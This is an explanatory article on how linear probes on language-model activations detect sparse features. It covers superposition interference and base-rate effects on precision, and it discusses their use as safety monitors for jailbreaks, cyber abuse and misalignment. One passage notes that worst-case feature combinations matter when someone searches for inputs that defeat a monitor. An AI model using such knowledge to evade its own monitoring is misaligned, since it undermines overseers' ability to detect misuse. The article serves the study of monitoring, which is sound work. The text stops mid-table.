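# Sensitivity and specificity of linear probes for sparse features

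## Linear probes, sparse features and the four possible outcomes

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal numbers to detect whether the network's input has some property, such as being in French or asking for help with a cyberattack. It can miss the property when it is present or report it when it is absent. Sensitivity is the share of inputs with the property that the probe detects. Specificity is the share of inputs without the property that the probe correctly marks as lacking it. Both terms come from medical testing, where the main difficulty with them is also familiar. A test for something rare can score high on both and still produce mostly false alarms.

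### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a list of numbers, often thousands long, called its activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations carry rich information about a model's computations but are opaque to people as raw numbers. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) instead uses "activation" for the value of a single neuron, which is one entry in the list, and "activation space" for the space in which the whole list is a point. Here, "activation" means the whole list, because that is what a probe reads.

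A feature is a property of the input that may be present or absent, but researchers define the term differently. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, defined a feature as an interpretable property that most humans would recognise. A definition like this is hard to avoid in probing, because somebody has to label examples as having the property or lacking it.

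An activation with d entries is a vector in d-dimensional space. Treating features as directions means claiming that each feature has its own fixed vector, and that the network represents the presence of the feature by adding some multiple of that vector to the activation. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, two features with directions W₁ and W₂ and strengths x₁ and x₂ together contribute x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The network may need a great deal of nonlinear computation to work out from the raw text that a passage is sarcastic.

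Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents it as the link between input properties and hidden activations that a researcher must assume before estimating any direction in a trained network. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some interpretable features are exceptions, with a more complicated geometry than a single line. A linear probe may fit such a feature poorly however much data it is trained on.

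### The score and the threshold

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation. It multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Suppose the activation is x = (2, −1, 3) and the probe's weights are w = (0.5, 1, 1). The score is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, so the probe fires if the threshold is 2.5 but not if it is 4. Since w is also a vector in activation space, the score measures how far x extends in the direction of w, multiplied by the length of w. The threshold sets a flat boundary that divides the space in two, and the probe fires for every activation on one side of it.

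Papers write the same rule in several ways. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, average the scores of all tokens in a text, add a constant b, map the result to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ, and compare it with a threshold τ. Because σ increases with its input, σ(w·x + b) > τ holds exactly when w·x > ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − b, so the rule still compares a score with a threshold.

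The weights come from labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline recipe: start from a labelled dataset and train a logistic regression classifier on the activations of one layer. The model itself does not change during any of this. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who introduced the method, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. (Their paper uses "features" for the numbers in a layer, the thing that is now usually called an activation, so a modern reader has to translate.)

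### What probes are for

Alain and Bengio described inserting a probe at a layer as a way to find out whether that part of a network holds any information about a given factor. They trained probes at successive points of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict which object a picture showed. The probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error then fell at almost every step, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

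This result arises because the network rearranges information about the picture from layer to layer until a weighted sum can pick it out. Later layers cannot contain more of that information than the pixels do, since each layer computes its output only from the layer before. A probe therefore tests only whether a feature is linearly readable at one layer. If it misses most occurrences of the feature, the model may still have registered them.

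The other use is monitoring. A company that runs a language model may want to catch dangerous requests, but having a second model of comparable size read everything can double the cost. A probe avoids most of that expense because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and added almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers they compared, though their best probes are not purely linear. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, also lists activation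 classifiers for cyber abuse among the safeguards the company added for GPT-5.6.

Rarity is also a problem in monitoring. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a future monitor for misaligned behaviour whose builders have thousands of examples of normal conduct but perhaps only one to three verified examples of misalignment. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, built a probe for high-stakes conversations that wrongly flagged an ordinary sentence about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit. Jokes about serious subjects lowered the probe's score, which makes it more likely to miss real cases.

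### Counting the outcomes

Write F = 1 when the feature is present in an input and F = 0 when it is absent. Write C = 1 when the probe fires and C = 0 when it doesn't. F is a fact about the input, in practice known only through somebody's label, and C is the output of the probe. Every input then falls into one of four cells. Suppose a researcher runs a probe for French on 1,000 tokens, of which 100 come from French passages, and gets these (invented) counts:

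| | French (F = 1) | Not French (F = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fires (C = 1) | 80 true positives (TP) | 45 false positives (FP) | 125 |
| Probe silent (C = 0) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the basic rates are fractions of these counts. They differ in what goes on the bottom.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula | In the example | Other names |
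|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | P(C = 1 given F = 1) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% | recall, hit rate, true positive rate (TPR) |
| Specificity | P(C = 0 given F = 0) | TN / (TN + FP) | 855 / 900 = 95% | true negative rate |
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(C = 1 given F = 0) | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 900 = 5% | false alarm rate; one minus specificity |
| Precision | P(F = 1 given C = 1) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 125 = 64% | positive predictive value |
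| Prevalence | P(F = 1) | (TP + FN) / all | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | base rate |
| Accuracy | P(C = F) | (TP + TN) / all | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% | share correct |

Sensitivity and precision are the two measures people most often confuse. Both have the 80 true positives as their numerator, but sensitivity divides them by the number of French tokens, while precision divides them by the number of tokens on which the probe fired. In this example, 36% of the tokens on which the probe fired are not French, even though the false positive rate is only 5%, because there are nine times as many non-French tokens as French ones. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, precision falls as the feature gets rarer.

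Medical papers tend to report sensitivity and specificity, while computer scientists tend to report precision and recall, which is another name for sensitivity. Gurnee and colleagues use precision, recall and their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is about 0.71 here. Kramár and colleagues give the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which is one minus sensitivity. Tyagi and Heimersheim report "Recall at FPR=0.01", which is the share of positive examples the probe catches when the threshold is set so that it fires on 1% of the negative ones.

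Precision and recall can also suggest what a probe is detecting. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high recall with low precision may mean that the model represents something more general than the intended feature, or that the probe's neurons respond to several unrelated features. High precision with low recall may mean that the probe detects something more specific, such as French nouns rather than French in general. Both interpretations are tentative, because a badly placed threshold can produce the same patterns.

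### "Sparse" and "sensitivity"

A sparse feature has low prevalence, meaning it is present in only a small share of inputs. A sparse probe has few non-zero weights. Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes, which use at most k neurons, for more than 100 features in seven language models. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. An ordinary probe that uses every entry of the activation can be trained to detect a very rare feature, and a one-neuron probe something as common as Python code in a dataset full of software.

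The word "sparse" also appears in "sparse autoencoder" (SAE), a network that learns without labels to re-express each activation using a large set of units called latents. Here "sparse" means that only a few latents are active at once. The autoencoder that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for the model Gemma-2-9b has 16,384 latents, with about 408 active on average. Each latent is meant to fire for one feature, so it can serve as a ready-made detector with the same four possible outcomes.

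"Sensitivity" has a second technical meaning in neuroscience. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the sensitivity of a neural response r to a stimulus feature s as I(s;r)/H(s). The entropy H(s) measures uncertainty about s before r is known, and the mutual information I(s;r) measures how much knowing r reduces that uncertainty. The ratio runs from 0, where the response carries no information about the feature, to 1, where an observer could infer the feature from the response without error.

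This is a different quantity. In the French example, with the probe's output as r and the presence of French as s, the ratio is about 0.46, while the detection rate is 80%. A probe that fires on every token has a detection rate of 100% but carries no information. If a probe instead fires on exactly the wrong tokens, its detection rate is zero, but its sensitivity in the neuroscientific sense is perfect because reversing its output would give the right answer every time. Pohl and colleagues also use "specificity" differently, calling it high when the stimulus explains most of the variation in the response. Both usages are valid, but readers can't infer from a claim that a unit is "sensitive to" a feature how many of the feature's occurrences it catches.

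### Why the two error rates pull against each other

Once training has fixed the weights, each token has one score, and only the threshold is left to choose. If every French token scored above every non-French token, a threshold between the two groups would produce no errors. Usually the groups overlap, partly because of interference. The directions of different features are not quite perpendicular, so other features present in the same token raise or lower the score.

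Raising the threshold can only reduce the set of tokens the probe fires on. Removing false positives improves specificity, while losing correct detections lowers sensitivity. Suppose a stricter threshold leaves the French probe firing on 60 of the 100 French tokens and 9 of the other 900. Specificity rises from 95% to 99%, and sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%. A laxer threshold might catch 95 of the French tokens but also fire on 180 of the others, which gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The weights are identical in all three cases, so readers can learn very little about the probe from its sensitivity without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Improving both rates together requires a different direction w, or a different layer, where the scores of French and non-French tokens overlap less.

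## How overlapping feature directions cause misses and false detections

A probe's scores for inputs with and without a feature overlap partly because feature directions overlap. A space with 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, and a language model probably represents far more properties of text than that. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap. Other features present in the input can then raise the probe's score and cause a false detection, or lower it and cause a miss.

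### Where the picture comes from

Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its current form in 2022. They credit earlier interpretability papers and compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and then rebuild the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

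With five features and two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three when the features were always active. When the features were rarely active, it represented all five in overlapping directions. With 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features were the first to overlap, forming pairs with exactly opposite directions.

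Rare features can share a dimension with few probe errors because they seldom occur together. Suppose the activation is h = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two features, each 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A probe that fires when h exceeds 0.5 detects the first feature correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and the probe misses it. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, the probe misses 1% of the first feature's occurrences and never fires falsely.

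A linear decoder has to recover the strength of every feature, which it can never do exactly with more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that, for two features in one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU decoder leaves a share that shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. A probe only has to put each score on the right side of a threshold. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) stresses that a probe can do this on every input even where exact reconstruction is impossible.

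### Signal plus interference

Take a probe whose weights are the feature's own direction a, scaled to length 1, and suppose that every active feature has strength 1. If k other features with directions a₁, …, a_k are active on the same token, the score is

a·x = F + a·a₁ + a·a₂ + … + a·a_k

The first term is the signal. Because a·a = 1, it equals 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Each remaining term is the cosine of the angle between the probe and one other active direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the score of any linear probe in the same way, and calls a term positive interference when it raises the score and negative interference when it lowers it.

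We can estimate the size of the sum by assuming that each of the other directions is random, equally likely to point anywhere. If we rotate the coordinates so that the probe lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector u is u₁, the first entry of u. Since u and −u are equally likely, u₁ averages zero. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and all entries have the same distribution, so u₁² averages 1/d. Each term therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/d. The variances of independent terms add, so the interference has mean 0 and variance k/d, which depends on how many features are active at once but not on how many are stored.

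The next few sections use the example of a layer with 1,024 dimensions and 50,000 features, 50 of them active at a time. The overlap between two feature directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/32, or 0.03. Fifty of these overlaps would add up to about 1.6 if they all had the same sign, enough to obscure the signal, but positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the sum is √(50/1,024), or about 0.22.

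The probe's scores thus cluster around 0 when the feature is absent and around 1 when it is present, with the same spread. A threshold of 0.5 is 2.26 standard deviations from either centre. If the scores are normally distributed, the probe misses the feature in about 1.2% of the tokens where it is present and falsely detects it in about 1.2% of the tokens where it is absent. Its sensitivity and specificity are therefore both about 98.8%. The next section considers whether that is good enough for a feature present in one token in a thousand.

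(Strictly, if exactly 50 features are active and the probe's own feature is one of them, only 49 are left to interfere, and the miss rate is nearer 1.1%. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, keeps the two cases apart for this reason.)

The error rates are very sensitive to the number of active features:

| Other active features (d = 1,024) | Standard deviation of interference | Errors in each direction at threshold 0.5 |
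|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 2 in 10 million |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 0.44 | 13% |

Increasing the width has the opposite effect. With 50 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation halves to 0.11 and the error rates fall to about 3 in a million.

### One related feature

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are rarely close to each other. Among 50,000 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the one closest to the probe would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which builds artificial activations for testing sparse autoencoders, gives a comparable figure of about 0.15 for its 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. According to the paper, even trillions of features would overlap less than this at the width of a modern language model.

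The directions of features with related meanings may be much closer together. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models align related features so that they share information, rather than keeping important features nearly perpendicular. Suppose the probe detects French and the direction for Italian has a cosine of 0.3 with the probe's direction (an invented figure). On Italian tokens with no French in them, the scores centre on 0.3 instead of 0. The threshold is only 0.2 higher, or 0.9 standard deviations, so about 18% of these tokens are falsely detected as French.

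That is about fifteen times the ordinary false positive rate, but it could easily go unnoticed. If one token in a thousand is Italian, the extra false detections raise the overall false positive rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, so an evaluation on general text would show 1.2% with or without them. To find the problem, an evaluator would have to measure the false positive rate on Italian text separately.

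The same overlap improves sensitivity when both features are present. Scores then centre on 1.3, and the probe misses about one occurrence in 6,800. With a cosine of −0.3, the probe almost never fires falsely on the other feature, but it misses 18% of its own feature's occurrences when both are present. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they occur together. The overlap helps a reader of the activations to decode this usual combination, but not an unusual one such as "Christmas in July".

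### When the assumptions fail

The 1.2% figure assumes equal strengths, random directions and a normal distribution. Equal strengths may be the assumption that matters most. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) study a toy model in which an active feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Using those strengths in the running example keeps the average at 1 but raises the miss rate far more than the false positive rate. The false positive rate roughly doubles, to 2.5%, because strong features add more interference than weak ones remove. The miss rate rises to 25%, because a quarter of the feature's occurrences now have a strength below 0.5 and are more likely than not to fall short of the threshold.

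The variance of the interference also depends on how strong the interfering features are. It equals the sum of their squared strengths divided by d, so one feature of strength 5 contributes as much as 25 features of strength 1.

When feature directions are random, their overlaps with the probe tend to cancel. The overlaps add up if features that are often active together all have small positive cosines with the probe, even when no single overlap is large enough to cause concern. For example, ten active features with a cosine of 0.05 each together raise the probe's score by 0.5. This moves the average score when the target feature is absent up to the threshold, so the probe fires falsely in about half of those cases.

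The normal distribution is the safest of the three assumptions, as long as the other two hold. Vompa proves without assuming normality that interference from k features exceeds t in a given direction with a probability of at most exp(−dt²/2k). In the running example, this bound guarantees an error rate below 7.7%, while the normal estimate is 1.2%. Vompa also compared the normal estimate with simulations of 2 to 24 active features in 64 to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The two agreed more closely as failures became rarer. All of the simulations used random directions, so they did not test related features.

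### What training can correct

A trained probe can use a different direction from the feature's own. Garg and colleagues distinguish the representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is present, from the probe vector, which is used to read the feature. For accurate reading, a feature's probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of other features, but the representation vectors need not be perpendicular to each other.

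In the example, a probe can remove its response to Italian by subtracting 0.3 times the Italian direction r from the French direction a. The new weights, a − 0.3r, give 0 on Italian and 0.91 on French. Dividing by 0.91 restores the French signal to 1 but amplifies the interference from everything else by about 5%. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate on Italian tokens falls from 18% to 1.5%, while the miss rate and the ordinary false positive rate both rise from 1.2% to 1.5%.

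Linear discriminant analysis makes this kind of correction automatically. It chooses

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the feature, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary within each class. If the other features occur independently of French, the difference of averages is the French direction itself. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that if both classes have the same variance in every direction, the correction does nothing and the formula returns the plain difference of averages. Even with somewhat uneven variance the two remain close, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), particularly with regularisation,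 a common adjustment that evens out the estimated covariance.

The formula removes more of the overlap when the related feature occurs more often in the data. In the running example, the activations have a variance of about 0.049 in a typical direction. Italian occurs in one token in a thousand and adds only 0.001 along its own direction, so the formula cancels about 2% of the overlap and the probe still fires on 18% of Italian tokens. If a fifth of the training examples contained Italian, the formula would cancel about three-quarters of the overlap, and the false detection rate on Italian tokens would fall to around 3%. A covariance correction therefore does little against a rare confusable feature unless someone deliberately includes examples of it, which the section on training data covers.

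Some training methods also don't fully apply the correction. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studied the max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. This classifier relies more on features that account for much of the variance in the activations, even when their correlation with the right answer is coincidental. Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction. On benchmarks with misleading correlations, it can improve results for the group of examples on which the classifier performs worst. The paper acknowledges that this approach assumes the high-variance features are the misleading ones. If they are useful instead, whitening could remove a helpful preference.

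Correction matters most when many features share a component. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which each representation vector is the sum of a large common vector and a vector of its own, with the individual vectors almost perpendicular to each other. All the representation vectors then point in nearly the same direction, so a probe along any one of them responds strongly to all the others. A different set of probe vectors can still read every feature accurately. A similar but less extreme overlap occurs in real models. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Concept Search* that broad clusters such as prompt type and task family dominated the angles between raw activations. They had to subtract each cluster's average before the angles between individual concepts became informative.

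With random directions, there is almost nothing to correct. Borobia and colleagues set out a floor that applies to every arrangement of directions and every set of linear readouts. If each readout gives exactly 1 on its own feature, its squared response to another feature, averaged over all pairs, is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

where F is here the number of features. For 50,000 features in 1,024 dimensions this is only 2% below 1/d, the value for plain random directions. The best possible set of linear probes would bring the average standard deviation down from 0.221 to 0.219, and the error rates from about 1.2% to 1.1%. An individual probe can do better than that average, but only if others do worse.

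### Inputs that no linear probe can separate

Sometimes no linear probe can detect a feature without also producing false detections. For example, three features in two dimensions could have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation is (0.71, 0.71) when only the third feature is active, (1, 1) when only the first two are active, and (0, 0) when none are. The point (0.71, 0.71) lies on the line between the other two. A weighted sum changes steadily along a line, so its value at a point in between cannot exceed both of its values at the ends. Any linear probe that fires when only the third feature is active must therefore also fire on at least one of the other two inputs. A nonlinear classifier could tell the three inputs apart by the lengths of their activations, which are 1, 1.41 and 0.

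Borobia and colleagues turned this into a test for any feature in any known set of directions. A linear probe can separate two sets of activations only if no weighted average of points in one set equals a weighted average of points in the other. The test finds the fewest active features at which two such averages can be equal. It writes the feature's direction as a combination of the other directions, with weights between −1 and 1. For each possible combination, it compares the sum of the positive weights with 1 plus the total size of the negative weights, and keeps the larger number. The smallest such number across all combinations is κ. A linear probe can separate presence from absence with up to s active features exactly when κ is greater than s. In the three-feature example, (0.71, 0.71) is the sum of 0.71 times each of the other two directions, so κ = 1.41, and a probe succeeds with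 one active feature but fails with two.

Computing κ for each feature means solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that existing solvers handle efficiently. Borobia and colleagues computed κ for small networks trained on an artificial task, with twice as many features as dimensions. At 400 dimensions, the worst feature's κ was about 10.5 under one training objective, 8.9 in an untrained random arrangement and just over 1 under ordinary squared error. How a network learned its features can therefore affect a probe more than how many dimensions the network has.

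The test assumes that a feature is either absent or present at full strength. If active features could be arbitrarily weak, an input with the feature could be almost identical to one without it, and no feature would pass. A version of the test that sets a minimum strength avoids this problem. In both versions, κ describes the worst case. A κ of 7.4 means that every linear probe fails on some combinations of eight active features, but it does not measure how often those combinations occur in text.

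### How many dimensions linear readout needs

Garg and colleagues proved that a layer with width of order k² log m is wide enough for linear probes to read all of its m features, each to within a fixed error, on every input with at most k active features. They also proved that no choice of representation and probe vectors works with a width below order (k²/log k) · log(m/k), so the sufficient width is close to the minimum. The result holds when features are either present or absent and each probe has its own threshold. Adding a constant to a probe's output and applying an increasing function such as the logistic does not lower the required width, since neither changes which inputs score higher than others.

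Nonlinear methods need much less width than linear probes. If the feature directions are known and k of the m features are active, a width of order k log(m/k) allows exact recovery. The recovery method searches for the feature values that reproduce the activation with the smallest total strength. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width needed for this method, but roughly quadruples it for linear probes. A model may therefore store features that its later layers could recover through several nonlinear steps but that no linear probe can read reliably.

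The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough allots an equal share of the permitted error to each interfering feature. In the running example, the permitted error is 0.5 and 50 features share it, so every overlap must stay below 0.01. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically overlap by 0.03. By the formula in the proof, keeping all the overlaps among 50,000 directions below 0.01 takes more than 430,000 dimensions. With that many, every feature could have a perpendicular direction of its own and superposition would be pointless. The bound is useful for much sparser inputs: with five active features instead of 50, about 4,300 dimensions would do. (Garg and colleagues are mainly interested in values of k no larger than the order of log m, and the natural logarithm of 50,000 is about 11.)

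Vompa's bound, from September 2026, is far less demanding because it covers less. It fixes which features are active, draws the feature directions at random, and asks how likely it is that all m readings fall within an error ε. Without other noise, the chance of failure is at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

The required width now grows in proportion to k instead of k². In the running example, about 6,450 dimensions give a 99% chance that all 50,000 probes are right about a given token. The example has only 1,024 dimensions, which is consistent with the earlier result that each probe errs 1.2% of the time, leaving several hundred of the 50,000 wrong on every token.

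The two bounds differ because typical interference grows more slowly with k than worst-case interference. Random overlaps of about 1/√d partly cancel, so k of them add up to about √(k/d), and keeping that sum small requires a width proportional to k. In the worst case, all k overlaps have the same sign and add up to about k/√d, so keeping the sum small requires a width proportional to k². Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound by showing that such combinations must exist if a layer is too narrow. In that case, some probe must overlap appreciably with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps share a sign, and an input that activates those k features together makes the probe fail.

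In the running example, the worst case is far worse than the typical case. The 50 directions most closely aligned with a given probe would have cosines averaging about 0.1, so together they would shift its score by about 5.3, more than ten times the threshold. The five closest alone would be enough to make it fire. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 features out of 50,000, so a random choice will practically never consist of the worst ones.

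Real text does not activate features at random, so neither bound determines how well a probe will work in practice. The typical-case bound better predicts performance on ordinary inputs if overlaps between feature directions are mostly unrelated to which features occur together. The worst-case bound is more relevant when someone searches for inputs that defeat a monitor, although they would still need to find text that activates the right combination of features.

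### How far real models fit the picture

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which findings from their toy networks would generalise to real ones. In an early test, *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tried to rebuild the activations of small models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, as sums of a few learned directions. This worked considerably better than it did for random data of the same kind, and in four BERT models the activations looked sparsest in the first and last layers. However, on artificial data the method's estimates followed the true number of active features only up to about 20 and then levelled off, so it could hardly have shown whether a layer had 50 active features.

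Liu, Liu and Gore looked for superposition in how language models represent tokens, because the number of tokens is known. A language model has a vocabulary of more than fifty thousand tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions. In four families of open models, they found strong superposition, meaning that the models represent all the tokens with overlapping vectors. The models also matched the predictions of a toy model in which squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/d, as they do for random directions. In the toy model, more frequent features tended to have longer vectors, and strongly represented features overlapped less. If this also holds in real models, interference affects rare features more than the k/d formula suggests.

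Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released matrices of feature directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders. Even with the best linear readouts, every matrix had more interference than a random set of directions of the same size, by about 0.5% to 20% relative to the theoretical floor. An excess of 20% would raise the running example's average error rate only modestly, from 1.1% to just under 2%. But in every matrix, the worst feature becomes unreadable by any linear probe when between 13 and 45 features are active at once, which is fewer than the same calculation gives for random directions.

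Part of that excess might have come from the way autoencoders learn. Borobia and colleagues tested this by comparing two sets of autoencoders that other researchers had trained the same way, one on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and one on a copy with random weights. On the random copy, the interference was within 0.7% of the floor in all ten layers, so what the model had learned seems to account for most of the excess. This is strong evidence, but only for one model, because there was no second pair to compare.

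Overlaps also appear to affect the models' own performance. Lu and colleagues measured the angles between pairs of concept directions and used them to predict a language model's errors. Models failed more often at two-step reasoning and at recalling facts in different languages when the relevant directions were closer together. Lu and colleagues did not measure probe errors, and a small angle could also reflect some other difficulty that the two concepts share. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every overlap is small and random.

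*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a real model's features are usually unknown. It also notes that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The number of active features, k, is just as uncertain. Vompa's autoencoders for the language model Qwen3-4B used at most 32 latents per activation because Vompa had set that limit in advance. Until there is an independent way to count k, the k/d formula can explain why a probe makes errors and how they should change with width, but the error rates have to be measured on labelled examples.

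## Why accuracy misleads when a feature is rare

Accuracy adds the share of inputs that are true positives to the share that are true negatives:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with weights that depend only on prevalence. For the French probe, accuracy was 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 95% = 93.5%. In the running example, 50 of the 50,000 features are active on each token, so a typical feature has a prevalence of 0.001, and specificity has 99.9% of the weight. If a probe went from detecting every occurrence of the feature to detecting none, its accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

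With a threshold of 0.5, interference makes the probe misclassify about 1.2% of tokens with the feature and about 1.2% of tokens without it, so its sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are all about 98.8%. A probe that never fires detects nothing, but its accuracy is higher, at 99.9%. Its only errors are the one token per thousand that has the feature, while the working probe makes about twelve errors per thousand tokens.

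Sensitivity alone is also misleading, since a probe that fires on every token has 100% sensitivity. Lowering the threshold in the running example from 0.5 to 0 raises sensitivity above 99.999%, but the probe then fires on half the tokens that lack the feature.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Someone looking at a token on which the probe has fired needs to know the precision. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability that the feature is present and the probe fires, divided by the probability that the probe fires at all:

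precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

In the running example, true detections occur at a rate of 0.001 × 0.988, or about 0.00099, and false detections at a rate of 0.999 × 0.0118, or about 0.0118. The precision is therefore about 7.7%, so roughly twelve of every thirteen detections are false.

The same calculation in odds shows why such a good probe does so badly. Before the probe fires, the odds that the feature is present are 1 to 999. A detection multiplies these odds by sensitivity divided by FPR, which is about 84. A detection is therefore strong evidence, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 12.

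Suppose a researcher runs a separate probe for each of the 50,000 features on a single token, to list everything the model represents there. The probes for the 50 active features give about 49 correct detections. The other 49,950 probes each have a 1.2% chance of firing falsely, which adds about 590 false detections. The resulting list of about 640 features leaves out only one active feature, but most of its entries are wrong.

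A rule that requires detections from several probes at once can still produce many false positives if it accepts any sufficiently large set of detections. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a similar case. A system checks each person against 1,000 indicators, and an innocent person matches each one independently with a probability of 0.5%. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it flags about 0.0226% of innocent people, or 226 in a city of a million.

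### How low the false positive rate has to be

For a rare feature, improving sensitivity hardly changes precision. Even if the probe in the running example caught every occurrence, its precision would rise only from 7.7% to 7.8%. The false positive rate (FPR) matters far more. With sensitivity held at 98.8%, an FPR of 0.1% would give a precision of about 50%, and an FPR of 0.01% would give about 91%. As a rule of thumb, a sensitive probe needs an FPR about equal to the prevalence for half of its detections to be correct, and about a tenth of the prevalence for nine in ten to be correct.

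A feature's rarity also affects how to read results at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). Tyagi and Heimersheim's "Recall at FPR=0.01" is a strict standard for a feature present in a tenth of inputs, but if the feature is present in only a thousandth, a probe with perfect recall at that FPR would have a precision of only 9%.

A probe is also more accurate than one that never fires if and only if its precision is above 50%, because each correct detection removes one error and each false detection adds one. The French probe has a precision of 64%, so its accuracy is higher than the 90% that a probe that never fires would get. The probe in the running example would have to cut its false positive rate to about a twelfth of its present level to match the accuracy of a probe that never fires.

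### Other summary measures on the same numbers

Several measures summarize a probe's performance in one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the feature's presence and the probe's output. It ranges from −1 to 1, and an uninformative probe scores 0.

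Two more measures summarize a probe's performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against FPR as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall, and it equals the average precision over all levels of recall.

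The table gives these measures for the probe from the running example at three levels of prevalence. The distribution of scores within each class is the same at all three.

| Measure | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
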